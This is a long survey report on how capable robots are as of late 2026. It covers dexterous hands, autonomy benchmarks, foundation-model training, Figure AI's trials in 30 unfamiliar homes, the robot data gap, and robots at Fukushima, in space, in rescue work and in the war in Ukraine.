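1X goes further and says that its new hand leaves data as the only barrier, but it is advertising its own product. Sharpa, which also sells hands, says robust, general-purpose dexterity that can compete with people's is "still far off". Goldberg doesn't think data will be enough. He points out that a one-millimetre error in where a finger touches an object can make the robot drop it.

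Remote control can test a robot's hand separately from its intelligence, because a person makes the decisions. If the operator can't thread a needle, the robot's hardware or controls must be at fault. The surgeons do well, but they have long training and a machine built for one kind of work. General-purpose robots have done worse. The roboticist Benjie Holson, a colleague of Brooks, judged from videos in 2025 that such systems were precise to only 1 to 3 centimetres. The operators felt no force at the wrist and could do little with the fingers beyond opening and closing them.

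Software seems to be a bigger obstacle than hardware in ordinary picking, sorting and folding, where even crude hands are good enough. Hardware matters more when the work is delicate, forceful or out of sight. The two are also linked, because a robot can learn about touch only from hands with touch sensors. Better hands should therefore produce better training data, but Tesla's difficulties suggest that making them by the thousand will take longer than making the first few.

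Robot hands can use tools under favourable conditions. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2026, the winning pair picked up a screwdriver and tightened 18 screws in under five minutes, about 16 seconds each, People's Daily Online reports. A practised worker would be quicker, but the task requires a steady grip and accurate alignment.

### Good parts in separate hands

Most abilities of the human hand now have a counterpart in some robot hand. Honda's hand can press with 50 newtons for two and a half minutes, whereas a person pinching at full strength tires within seconds. The Pantheon Hand 20, from a Chinese company, weighs 290 grams and grips with 500 newtons, about as hard as a strong man, though its motors sit outside the hand. Gel sensors can detect very fine surface detail. Combining these abilities in a hand of human size that survives daily work is much harder. Honda's hand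 has completed 450,000 test cycles, about as many as seven weeks of picking goods in a busy warehouse would require.

1X says it has achieved the combination in a hand that is waterproof, positions its fingers to within 0.2 mm, senses both pressure and sideways pull, and gives way undamaged when hit with a hammer. The company had made hundreds by July 2026. However, the durability tests it describes cover components, single fingers and wrists, not months of work by a complete hand.

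Living skin still has no robot equivalent. It holds sensors for pressure, stretch, vibration, temperature and pain in a soft layer a few millimetres thick, covers the whole hand and renews itself. Robots also lack some of the skills that such skin makes possible. Brooks's example is reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, recognising several objects by feel and pulling out the right one. 1X's demonstrations include zipping a jacket and plugging in a USB-C charger, but no comparable search by touch. Electricians, plumbers and car mechanics often work by feel, with one hand behind a panel and out of any camera's view.

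## How well do robots handle objects today, and how fast are they learning?

Robots can pick thousands of different products off warehouse shelves with very few mistakes, but in early 2026 none could put together a flat-pack dressing table. In the largest published test, humanoids finished simple chores a little over half the time in homes they had never entered. Progress was slow for much of 2025 and has been much faster since September 2026, mainly because of language models that control robots by writing code.

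### Fourteen tasks, five levels

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), published by Epoch AI in February, is a broad survey of what robots can do without human control. It covers 14 tasks and judges robots' ability at each by the best performer, whatever its shape. It leaves out robots that follow a fixed script or have a person steering them, which excludes most factory robots.

| Level | What it means | Tasks at this level |
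|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Single skills work, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in lab | Most of the task works fairly reliably in controlled conditions | Sorting packages on a conveyor; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
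| Pilot deployment | Robots do it for real, in a limited area or scope | Taking a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use with proven economic value | Picking and placing varied items; inspecting things underwater |

Three of the four tasks in the top two levels mainly involve moving from place to place. A robot crossing a room can be 10 cm off course without harm, but one reaching for a glass can't. Of the 11 tasks that mainly involve handling objects, only warehouse picking was rated above "validated in lab".

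Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain don't consider this the main obstacle, because a robot can work 20 hours a day. Those longer hours make up for the slower speed only in the faster robots. A robot working 20 hours a day, seven days a week, works 3.5 times as many hours as a person with a 40-hour week. It therefore matches that person's weekly output if it is 3.5 times slower, but does only about a third as much if it is ten times slower. Speed matters less in a home, where the robot can fold laundry while the owner is out.

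They see a bigger obstacle in transfer, which means doing a learned task with objects or in places that weren't in the training data. In most demonstrations, the makers had tuned the robot for one task in one setting. For example, a robot from the American company Physical Intelligence unlocked a door and a lockbox, but it lined up the key without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks. Laundry and tidying were the exceptions. Physical Intelligence trained one model on data from about 104 homes, and it did nearly as well in new homes as a model trained in those homes.

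### The warehouse and the dressing table

Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed robot arm, moves books, bottles and bags of sweets in and out of storage compartments at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers, apparently faster than people. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such robots are more than 99% reliable in warehouses, and possibly 99.9%.

These robots succeed partly because the warehouse makes their work easier. Vulcan works in an area closed to people, with compartments of a known layout, and it calls for a person when it can't handle an item. A worker has to bring Stretch to the right container. The job is also simple, since each pick takes seconds and has little effect on the next one.

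Rivière and Denain's furniture test, which most adults could pass, requires a robot to build a dressing table from a design it has never practised. The robot can take up to four times as long as a person usually would, and the table has to be sturdy enough for normal use. In the closest attempt, at the University of California, Berkeley, a robot picked up wooden planks and held them in position while a person drove in the screws. It could handle only one type of plank, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to grip.

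How well robots handle cables depends a lot on the setting, even when the skill is similar. The Chinese battery maker CATL says its humanoids plug connectors into battery packs at human speed and with 99% reliability, even though the attached cables twist and sag. Yet no robot has tried to wire up a desktop computer, which requires routing several kinds of cable through a cramped case that the robot can barely see into.

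Robots also fold simple laundry more reliably than difficult items. A robot from Dyna Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours without help, succeeding 99.4% of the time. Its reported speed was 60% of a person's, which seems too high for a robot that averaged about one napkin every 100 seconds. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts but only 75% on harder items such as jeans. An inside-out T-shirt took its robot about 20 times as long as a person.

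Some of the February ratings are already out of date. According to Rivière and Denain, Figure AI's package-sorting robot was about four times slower than an average worker in February. The company's Figure 03 has since nearly matched an intern over ten hours.

### How a robot foundation model learns

Most of the household results rely on a robot foundation model, a large network that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. The model takes in camera images, the robot's joint angles and usually an instruction such as "fold the towel", and outputs the robot's next movements.

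Most of the training is imitation. Each example pairs what the robot's sensors registered at one moment with what a demonstrator did next. The network predicts the action, an algorithm measures how far off the prediction was, and it then adjusts the network slightly to reduce the error. The simplest measure is:

error = average of (predicted action − demonstrated action)²

Many developers now use a more elaborate training method than averaging demonstrations, because there are often several good ways to do a task. If half the demonstrators grasp a cup from the left and half from the right, the average of the two motions sends the robot's hand straight into the cup.

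The best examples come from teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot from a distance, because the recording contains the exact position of every motor as well as the video. But an hour of work by one person and one robot yields at most an hour of data. A cheaper method is to give people a hand-held gripper with sensors and let them do chores without a robot. *RDT2* collected more than 10,000 hours of demonstrations with a hand-held device.

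Ordinary video of people is even cheaper but harder to use, because it contains no motor commands and, as Brooks objected, no record of force. In Figure's *Project Go-Big*, a humanoid learned to navigate from human video alone, but the model only had to output a walking speed and direction, which is much simpler than controlling ten fingers.

Simulation still works better for legs than for hands. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes a program that coordinates the robot's whole body and learned entirely in simulation, across more than 200,000 parallel environments. Finally, a real robot can learn by trial and error, as the racing robots did in simulation. This is slow and wears out the hardware, but it exposes the robot to its own mistakes, which polished demonstrations leave out.

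Companies weight these sources differently. Rivière and Denain write that Physical Intelligence, Figure AI and Google DeepMind had built on models that already connected images with text, 1X on a model that generates video, Skild AI on huge simulations, and Generalist AI on recordings of real-world handling.

To adapt the model to a new job, developers go through several rounds of recording demonstrations, training the model, testing it on the robot and using the failures to decide what to record next. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) describes partners doing this with its models in kitchens, in warehouses and on a wheel loader in Utah. One start-up, Almond, had its robot smoothing the edges of parts for its own assembly after four days of this process. Most of these robots relied on a model running in a data centre, and some had trouble with their network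 connection.

There is fairly good evidence that broad pretraining helps. In 1,800 real attempts and 47,000 simulated ones, the Toyota Research Institute found that a pretrained model matched or beat models trained from scratch on a single task, for nearly all the tasks tested. Skills can also transfer between different robots. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026), Physical Intelligence's π0.7 model folded clothes with two industrial arms after learning to fold only on much smaller, hobby-grade ones. It had, however, used the industrial arms for other tasks.

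### Thirty unfamiliar homes

Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) says the biggest challenge in robotics is generalisation, not agility or dexterity. In September 2026, Figure AI ran an unusually large test of generalisation by sending humanoids with a new model, Helix 2.5, into 30 homes it had rented in the Bay Area (Adcock, 2026).

Park (2026), in *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델*, sets out the rules. Figure AI collected no data in the 30 homes. The toys, towels and bedding were also new to the robots, and both an AI model and a person checked that none of them appeared in the data for the chores. Staff scattered the toys, crumpled the towels and messed up the beds before each attempt. The robot then had to do one of three chores:

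- put all 13 to 15 toys in a basket, with a limit of one minute per toy
- fold four towels and put them in a basket, with a limit of three minutes per towel
- put both pillows and both top corners of the duvet in place and spread the duvet flat

There was no partial credit, and an attempt counted as a failure if a person had to step in for safety.

| Chore | Without pretraining | With pretraining |
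|---|---|---|
| Toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| All attempts | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure AI's text gives the lower total as 9%, but Park points out that the counts come to 8.3%.

The models in the two columns have the same design and the same training on the three chores. They differ only in that Helix 2.5 was first trained on Index, the company's collection of recordings of people doing ordinary activities. None of the three chores made up more than 1.9% of Index, according to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the evaluation was blind. This is a careful design for a company testing its own product.

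The comparison still makes Index look more useful than it would be in practice, because the weaker model started from random values, which few companies would do. Figure AI built its previous model, Helix 02, on a network already trained on images and text. The gain over Helix 02 was smaller but still useful. Helix 2.5 matched its success rate with half as much data on the chores, even though Helix 02 had trained in the place where the company tested it.

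The homes and objects were new to the robot, but Figure AI had trained a separate version of the model for each of the three chores, with data from other places. Others in the industry say Helix 2.5 doesn't generalise at all, according to the headline of 极客公园's *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化* (2026). That seems too harsh, because a robot that had only memorised a few rooms would not make two-thirds of the beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. But the trials don't show whether the robot could learn to load a dishwasher from a spoken explanation, as a house guest could.

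The robot is also slow. Four towels took it more than five minutes in the company's video, according to 智东西's *Figure新模型来了，零样本走进30个陌生家庭干家务，验证人机转换Scaling Law* (2026). A household would want all three chores done, and if success on one doesn't affect the others, the robot would manage that in about one visit out of six. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, sees a "substantial gap" between such results and dependable housework.

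### Why small mistakes ruin long tasks

If a task has n steps, each works with probability p, and one failure ruins everything, then:

chance of finishing the task = pⁿ

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 20-step task only about 82% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 98% of the time. Longer tasks fail more often. In January 2026, Figure AI showed a humanoid unloading and reloading a dishwasher in 61 actions, as Ngo (2026) reports in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*. With 99% success per action, the robot would finish that task only 54% of the time, so one successful video is weak evidence that it is dependable.

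The same formula explains the results from the 30 homes. The robot had its lowest success rate, 40%, on picking up toys, because clearing a room meant picking up about 14 of them. That rate implies that it succeeds with each toy about 94% of the time, compared with 89% for each towel. Without pretraining on human recordings, the figure for toys was about 81%. Pretraining therefore cut the failure rate per toy by about two-thirds, from 19% to 6%, which made the robot eight times as likely to clear the room. Cutting failures by two-thirds again would raise its success rate to about 75%.

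A slip need not ruin the task, however, if the robot notices and corrects it. In one video, Helix 2.5 missed the last toy, changed its angle and tried again. It also steps back from the bed or walks round to the other side when the duvet isn't straight. If the robot recovers from a share r of its slips, the formula becomes:

chance of finishing the task = (1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

For a 20-step task, this gives:

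| Success per step | No recovery | Recovers from half its slips | Recovers from nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 60% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |

A robot that recovers from nine in ten of its slips fails as often as one that makes a tenth as many slips but recovers from none. Recovering may be easier than avoiding slips, because a clumsy robot can still finish the job if it keeps checking its work. People often do this when they thread a needle or fit a key into a lock in the dark.

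Some mistakes can't be undone, though. Rivière and Denain give this as one reason why cooking is so hard, since overcooked pasta can't be fixed. If one of the 20 steps is irreversible and works 99% of the time, the whole task can succeed at most 99% of the time, however well the robot handles the others. Retries also take time, which a robot on a moving production line may not have.

The formulas also assume that one slip doesn't make the next more likely, which is often false for a robot trained by imitation. People demonstrating how to fold a towel rarely drop it halfway through, so the robot has little training in what to do once the towel is on the floor. Developers deal with this by having a person take over when the robot goes wrong and adding the correction to the training data.

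Robots can also rely on people to help them recover from mistakes. The package-sorting machines of Ambi Robotics, an American company, drop a package a few times an hour, and human operators help out. This takes little labor in a warehouse, where one person can watch several machines, but a towel-folding robot at home would save a family little or no work if they had to help it several times an hour.

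### Language models at the controls

Until recently, people had to rely mostly on companies' own videos to judge how fast robots were improving. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines the results of many robot benchmarks into one rating, similar to a chess rating. A 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring a rival on the same benchmark. The starting point is π0, a Physical Intelligence model that had the highest rating in the index in October 2024.

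The leading model's odds of beating π0 doubled about every five months for two years, and have doubled about every five weeks since September 2026. Playground also tracks the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time. That share rose from 17% to 25% in the year to August 2026 and reached 43% by late November. Models made no measurable progress on precision tasks in that year, but the leader's odds on them then rose 21-fold in three months.

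The two highest-rated systems are now general language models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which control robots by writing code. Among 21 language models, those better at ordinary programming usually do better with robots too. GPT-6.2 Astra's rating is 382 points higher than its programming scores would predict, which means its odds of beating another system are about nine times the predicted odds. Playground suspects that the companies have begun training their models specifically on robot control, though the public results can't confirm this.

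The absolute results are much more modest. On RoboDojo-RC, a benchmark with real robots, the best language model fully completes one in ten of the hardest tasks. Including failed attempts, each completed task takes about 30 minutes and $115 in model fees, so a single attempt averages about three minutes and $11.50.

Playground calculates that if the pace since September continued for a year, the best model would complete about nine in ten of these tasks, and fewer failures alone would bring the cost to about $12 each. At the slower two-year pace, which is based on more data, it would complete about a quarter. The odds of success rose roughly ninefold in three months, but about fivefold of that came from two models released within eight days of each other. Those two models might be the start of a trend or a single jump, and a few more releases should settle which. Dedicated robot models have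 continued to improve at the slower pace.

A dedicated robot model, rather than a language model, led the simulated version of RoboDojo around the start of December. The model, from the Chinese company Manifold AI, had an average success rate of 36% and ranked ahead of entries from OpenAI, Nvidia and Physical Intelligence, according to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

### The 100,000-year data gap

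*Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (Goldberg, 2025) makes the best-known argument for expecting slow progress. Goldberg was replying to people such as Elon Musk and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, who, according to The Robot Report, expect the methods behind chatbots to produce robot surgeons and butlers within a few years.

Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images behind a modern AI model. He doesn't show the arithmetic, but a rough calculation for text alone gives a similar figure. A large language model of 2024 was trained on around 15 trillion tokens (word fragments), or about 11 trillion words. A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 86,000 years to finish. The largest robot dataset that Goldberg knew of in 2025 contained about one year of recordings and had taken just under a year to collect.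 At that rate, he writes, robots would catch up in 100,000 years.

That comparison, including its illustrative date, is based on the playing time of the two collections, not how much robots or chatbots can learn from them. An hour of reading contains about 20,000 tokens, whereas an hour of robot recording contains video from several cameras and dozens of joint positions many times a second, much of it nearly identical from one moment to the next. No one knows whether robots need as much data as chatbots did. A 20-year-old has been awake for about 13 years and can handle almost any object, though evolution gave that person a long head start.

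The simplest reply is that robots can collect data in parallel. A hundred thousand robots would record 100,000 years of data in one year. Generalist AI already had 270,000 hours of recordings, or about 31 years, by November 2025. Figure AI says its Index dataset grows by 35 minutes every second, which is equivalent to 2,100 people recording around the clock. At that rate, Index would reach 100,000 years of data in about 48 years, or in under five if the company recorded ten times as many people.

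The most important shortage in robot training data is probably variety in objects, rooms and things that go wrong, because many hours of similar data don't help much. The world's five million factory robots together operate for 100,000 years in about a week, but companies save little of that data, and much of it would show the same weld on the same car frame. Ambi's machines have collected 200,000 hours of data, by Goldberg's count, while sorting 100 million packages. That is more than 20 years of experience, almost all of it with packages.

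Another reply is that robots can learn from data that doesn't come from robots. Goldberg doubted this in 2025. He noted that YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but he thought extracting precise finger movements from a flat picture was so hard that he did not expect a solution in the foreseeable future. The trials in 30 homes are the best evidence against him so far, since robots scored 56% with recordings of people and 8% without them. But a robot can be off by a centimetre and still handle toys, towels and duvets, and it needs little sense of touch to do so. The trials therefore don't show that a robot can learn from such recordings to light a match, the sort of skill Brooks had in mind when he said video would not be enough.

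Figure AI also reports that more human data improves its models predictably. It trained four models on increasing amounts of data from Index, with the largest amount eight times the smallest, and the error in predicting a robot's next movement fell smoothly with each doubling. The company was able to forecast the error of the model trained on the most data almost exactly. However, this covers only three doublings, and going from one year of data to 100,000 years would take about 17. A smaller prediction error also doesn't translate directly into more success at tasks such as making beds.

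A more basic objection is that robots may not need to train on as much data of their own as chatbots did. GPT-6.2 Astra leads Playground's index, although no collection of robot recordings is close to 100,000 years long. It uses what it learned from text, images and code, and can reason about why a grasp failed. If such models keep improving at their recent pace, the data gap will matter much less than Goldberg expected, at least for tasks that allow time to think. The gap may matter more for fast, delicate work, where a robot has to react within a fraction of a second and can't wait for a model to write more code.

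Goldberg accepts that learning from data will eventually produce general-purpose robots. For the next few years, he advises combining it with older engineering, such as geometric motion planning, to make robots reliable enough to sell for narrow jobs, where they can gather data as they work. Waymo's driverless taxis and Ambi's sorters already do this. He co-founded Ambi, so the advice suits his business, but makers of general-purpose robots do face a real difficulty, because they need varied data to win customers and can't get that data until they have them. Physical Intelligence still had no revenue in October 2026, when it was in talks that would value it at about $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet*).

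## Who copes better with hostile environments?

Robots are the better choice wherever a person would die within minutes, such as inside a melted-down reactor or on a road patrolled by attack drones. People do better in rain, mud and rubble, where the danger is smaller but the work is less predictable. Some machines survive for years in places that would kill a person, but get very little done there.

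### What bodies and machines can stand

The human body has to keep its core near 37°C. In hot weather it sheds heat mainly by sweating, which works only if the sweat evaporates, so humid heat is the most dangerous kind. Scientists measure it by the wet-bulb temperature, the reading of a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. In theory a resting person can survive a wet-bulb temperature of up to 35°C for some hours. In experiments at Pennsylvania State University, healthy young adults doing light activity began to overheat at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C.

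Cold impairs people's dexterity long before it kills them. Fingers become clumsy when their skin cools below about 15°C, and someone who falls into near-freezing water may lose useful control of their hands within ten minutes.

| Hazard | Person without equipment | Person with equipment | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | Overheats at a wet-bulb temperature of about 31°C | Firefighters enter burning buildings for short spells | Most lithium-ion batteries work up to about 60°C |
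| Cold | Hands fail early | People work through polar winters | Most lithium-ion batteries shouldn't charge below 0°C; Mars rovers carry heaters |
| Water pressure | Brief dives, rarely past 100 m | Commercial divers work down to about 300 m | Remotely controlled vehicles have reached the deepest seabed, almost 11,000 m down |
| Lack of oxygen | Faints quickly in air with much less than 10% oxygen (normal air has 21%) | A firefighter's cylinder lasts 30 to 45 minutes | Electric robots need none |
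| Gamma radiation | 4 to 5 grays at once kill about half of people without treatment | Suits keep out radioactive dust but barely slow gamma rays | Ordinary electronics often survive tens of grays or more |

Protective equipment is expensive and slows people down. A firefighter's clothing and breathing set weigh over 20 kg and can cost $10,000 or more. Divers who work at 300 metres live in a pressurised chamber for weeks and need more than a week to return to normal pressure. Astronauts in spacesuits have to bend their fingers against the air pressure in the glove, which can cut grip strength by about half. Thick gloves also block much of the sense of touch, so people lose part of the dexterity that made them worth sending.

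Heat, cold and grit limit today's humanoid robots. Boston Dynamics rates its Atlas for −20°C to 40°C, and a worker with the right clothes can go beyond both ends of that range. Ordinary motor magnets can weaken permanently above about 80°C, and grit wears the seals that keep water out of the joints. Engineers can overcome most of these limits with special magnets, heaters or oil-filled housings that resist deep-sea pressure. But a robot built for one hazard is often poorly suited to another, whereas a person can adapt by changing clothes.

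### Nine-tenths of a gram at Fukushima

After a tsunami hit Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, the fuel in three of its reactors melted and then solidified. World Nuclear News' *Fuel debris removal from Fukushima reactors delayed* puts the debris at 880 tonnes. The plant's owner, TEPCO, has removed about 0.9 grams, roughly a billionth of the total, according to Jiji Press' *TEPCO Begins Probe inside Meltdown-Hit Fukushima Reactor* (2026). It did so in two trial retrievals, in November 2024 and April 2025, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency.

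Radiation prevents people from going in to fetch the debris. TEPCO's *Results of RPV internal investigation* (2026) reports dose rates of up to about 5 or 9 grays per hour inside the Unit 2 reactor vessel, depending on which radioactive element is responsible. Within an hour, a person there would absorb a dose that kills half of the people exposed to it. The highest dose rate on TEPCO's diagram of the building is 70 grays per hour, which would deliver the same dose in about four minutes.

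Electronics survive radiation longer than people do, but not indefinitely. Gamma rays knock electrons loose in a chip's insulating layers, and the charge left behind builds up until the transistors stop switching properly. *Physics-Guided Robotic Radiation Source Localization along Arbitrary Measurement Paths in Unstructured Environments* (2026) cites a test in which Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot withstood 413 rem, or 82 times a worker's annual limit. The test shows only that Spot can survive about 4 grays, a dose that might kill a person. In another test the paper cites, the power circuit of a small computer began to fail at about 111 grays. The circuit would reach that dose in roughly 12 to 24 hours at the highest rates measured in the vessel, or in about an hour and a half at the worst spot on the diagram.

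Robots have failed at Fukushima for several reasons. In February 2017, TEPCO pulled out a cleaning robot after about two hours because of glitches probably caused by radiation. A week later, a scorpion-shaped robot failed because of what Nuclear Engineering International describes as a technical flaw, and TEPCO left it inside. In 2024, the first trial retrieval of fuel debris stopped when workers found they had connected the device's push pipes in the wrong order. According to the American Nuclear Society's *TEPCO restarts trial retrieval of Fukushima fuel debris* (2024), it stopped again when the cameras went dark, and TEPCO suspected radiation was the cause.

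The next attempt uses a much larger machine, a 22-metre arm with 18 axes that weighs 4.6 tonnes. IRID (2026), the Japanese institute that developed it, had been working on the project since 2017. The arm must pass through an opening with 10 to 20 millimetres to spare, according to TEPCO's *Unit 2 PCV Internal Investigation/Status of Fuel Debris Trial Retrieval* (2026). Operators use a mouse and a virtual model of the reactor to run movements they have already rehearsed on a full-size copy.

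In July 2026, before the arm had entered the reactor, the brake on one of its joints failed to release, and TEPCO concluded that the motor needed replacing. The arm's cameras can't withstand the full planned radiation dose, so a second, two-armed robot in the entrance chamber will replace them as they fail. If the arm gets stuck and nothing else works, TEPCO would consider cutting it off.

The arm finally went in on 2 October. It will spend the first three to four months clearing a path and mapping the inside, and Jiji Press expects it to collect several grams of debris next year. Full-scale removal won't begin until 2037 at the earliest. TEPCO said it needed 12 to 15 years to prepare (Yamaguchi, 2025, *Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant faces new delay in removing melted fuel debris*). Starting in 2037, robots would have to remove about 170 kg a day to meet the government's 2051 target for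 the whole clean-up.

Simpler devices have survived better, though they do less. In April 2026, workers pushed a fibrescope, a thin bundle of glass fibres that carries an image out to a camera, into the Unit 2 vessel. Because its tip contains no electronics, it can absorb 1.2 million grays, the dose it would receive in about two years at the worst spot on the diagram. But it can't turn, focus or pick anything up. The workers inserted it by hand in an area where the dose rate was about 4 millisieverts per hour. At that rate, a worker would receive 20 millisieverts, the average yearly limit for nuclear workers in Japan, in five hours.

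Small drones flew 21 missions in Fukushima Daiichi's Unit 3 in March 2026 and found a hole up to three metres wide in the bottom of the reactor vessel, according to Kommersant's *В корпусе третьего реактора «Фукусимы-1» обнаружили трехметровую прожженную дыру* (2026). Kim (2026), in *日 후쿠시마 원전 폐로에 'AI 로봇' 투입*, reports that Japan now wants autonomous robots to survey the buildings and cut pipes, and plans to budget about 400 billion yen for related work. Better AI could spare operators from rehearsing every movement, but it won't make a camera last longer, and most of the failures so far were mechanical or electrical.

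### Three days on the Moon and 14 years on Mars

Space is also deadly without equipment, but there people have sometimes gone in person, so it is possible to compare what they got done.

| Explorer | Time on the surface | Distance | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 17, two astronauts with a car | 3 days, including 22 hours outside | about 36 km | 110 kg, brought to Earth |
| Lunokhod 2, Soviet Moon rover steered from Earth | about 4 months | 39 km | None |
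| Opportunity, Mars rover | 14 years | 45 km | None |
| Perseverance, Mars rover, to December 2025 | almost 5 years | about 40 km | About 30 small tubes, still on Mars |

Steve Squyres, chief scientist for the Mars rover Opportunity, has written that a person could do most of what a rover does on a perfect day in under a minute. Part of the reason is that a radio signal takes 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so nobody can steer a rover there directly. Controllers usually send a day's commands at once and find out later what happened. The delay to the Moon is only about 1.3 seconds each way, and the lunar rover Lunokhod 2, built with 1970s technology, covered nearly as much ground in four months as Opportunity did in 14 years.

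Better software has already reduced the problem of delay. Perseverance has chosen its own path around obstacles for about 90% of the distance it has driven. In December 2025 it also followed routes planned by an AI model instead of an engineer. Its top speed is still only about 150 metres an hour, because its nuclear generator supplies little more than 100 watts. Its main computer is far slower than a modern phone because it uses an old design that can withstand radiation. A harsh environment can therefore limit how much intelligence a robot carries.

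The astronauts could also free stuck equipment themselves. NASA's InSight lander carried a probe that was meant to hammer itself up to five metres into Mars, but it couldn't get enough grip in the soil. Engineers spent almost two years trying to help it with the lander's arm before they gave up. On the Moon, Apollo 15's drill also got stuck, but two astronauts freed the core sample by heaving on it with their shoulders.

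People were much more productive per day than robots, but far more expensive. Apollo cost around $260 billion in 2020 dollars, nearly a hundred times as much as Perseverance. For that money, NASA could have sent rovers to dozens of places on Mars and lost many of them without anyone dying. Robots are better suited to looking at many places over many years, and astronauts to digging, drilling and repairing things in one place.

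### Caves, mines and fallen buildings

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested how well robots can explore underground in its Subterranean Challenge, which ended in a Kentucky cavern in September 2021. Teams sent walking, rolling and flying robots into an unfamiliar course of tunnels, caves and an imitation underground station. They had an hour to find 40 objects, including phones, backpacks and dummies representing survivors, and report each one's position to within five metres. Only one person per team could supervise the robots. Radio signals fade quickly underground, so some robots dropped relays, and all had to work without instructions at times.

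The winning team, CERBERUS, found 23 of the 40 objects and beat an Australian team on a tie-break. That was impressive for 2021, but the robots only had to find the dummies, while a real survivor might also need someone to lift a beam, stop the bleeding and carry them out.

Most robots at disaster sites still do this sort of scouting. When a car park in New York collapsed in April 2023, the fire department withdrew its crews from the unstable building and sent in a robot dog and drones. Mining companies use drones to map tunnels that people can't safely enter, where a roof fall would destroy only the drone. A company that members of the Australian team founded supplies technology for this mapping.

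Small gaps are much harder for robots. After the Myanmar earthquake in March 2025, rescuers from Singapore searched the rubble with ten living cockroaches that carried tiny infrared cameras and electrodes for steering. They found no survivors. The engineers used an insect's legs and metabolism instead of building a robot of the same size, which could carry very little battery.

Some rescues still depend on human bodies at every stage. In 2018, divers brought 12 boys and their football coach out of a flooded cave in Thailand. They felt their way through muddy water and passages so tight that they had to take off their air cylinders. One diver died during the operation. No robot available then could have done that work, and probably none could today.

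A robot that breaks down can make a rescue harder. *Robot-Assisted Nuclear Disaster Response* (2022) warns that failed robots may block later ones. *Few common failure cases in mobile robots* (2015), based partly on inspection robots at the physics laboratory CERN, describes failures that require a person to go in and recover the robot. If the place is too dangerous for a person to enter, the robot stays there.

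### Ground robots in Ukraine

The largest use of robots in a deadly environment is in the war in Ukraine. Small explosive drones have made the roads near the front so dangerous that ordinary vehicles can hardly use them. Ukraine also has ground robots, mostly small wheeled or tracked vehicles. They completed a record 31,398 missions in October 2026, about a thousand a day, compared with 7,511 in January, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). The vast majority of these missions carried supplies. Others evacuated wounded soldiers, laid or cleared mines, or attacked.

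The figures come from a scheme in which units earn points for each successful mission and spend them on equipment. They show that robots now do a lot of useful work, but not how many robots failed to reach their destinations.

Russian losses give some idea of the danger to ground robots. *More than 3,000 russian UGVs struck by drones* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reported in September that Ukraine had hit over 3,000 Russian ground robots that year. *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that the figure had passed 4,000 by late November. The Ukrainian General Staff's count since 2022 is only 3,213, though it may leave out robots that were hit but not destroyed. Ukraine also says these losses are forcing Russia to use soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs again. If so, people take over this necessary work when the robots run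 out.

Both armies accept such losses because losing a robot costs money but doesn't kill a soldier. In one recent attack near Lyman, Ukraine sent 28 armed robots and no soldiers. Some carried grenade launchers or anti-tank weapons and others were rolling bombs, according to Russian accounts in Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman*. Russian drones defeated the robots. Axe (2026) argues in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* that the defeat won't matter much, because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands.

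The front may have fewer soldiers in the open, but the robots still need people. Soldiers steer most of them over a video link, and others load, charge and repair them. A robot can carry a wounded soldier to safety, but if the soldier can't climb on, someone has to lift them aboard.

The link is also a weak point, because the enemy can jam it. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes two remedies: fibre-optic cables that unspool behind the vehicle, and more autonomy. A cable can't be jammed but can snag or break. Autonomy would let a robot finish a supply run after losing contact, and driving a known route is among the easier skills to automate. Better AI could therefore replace many of the drivers before it replaces the mechanics.

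### Mud, rain and crawl spaces

Most outdoor and dirty work involves no deadly hazard. People in ordinary clothes can manage on a farm track after rain, in a half-built house or in the space under a kitchen floor, where robots often get stuck. Some of these difficulties come from the robot's body, and others from poor judgement that better AI could correct.

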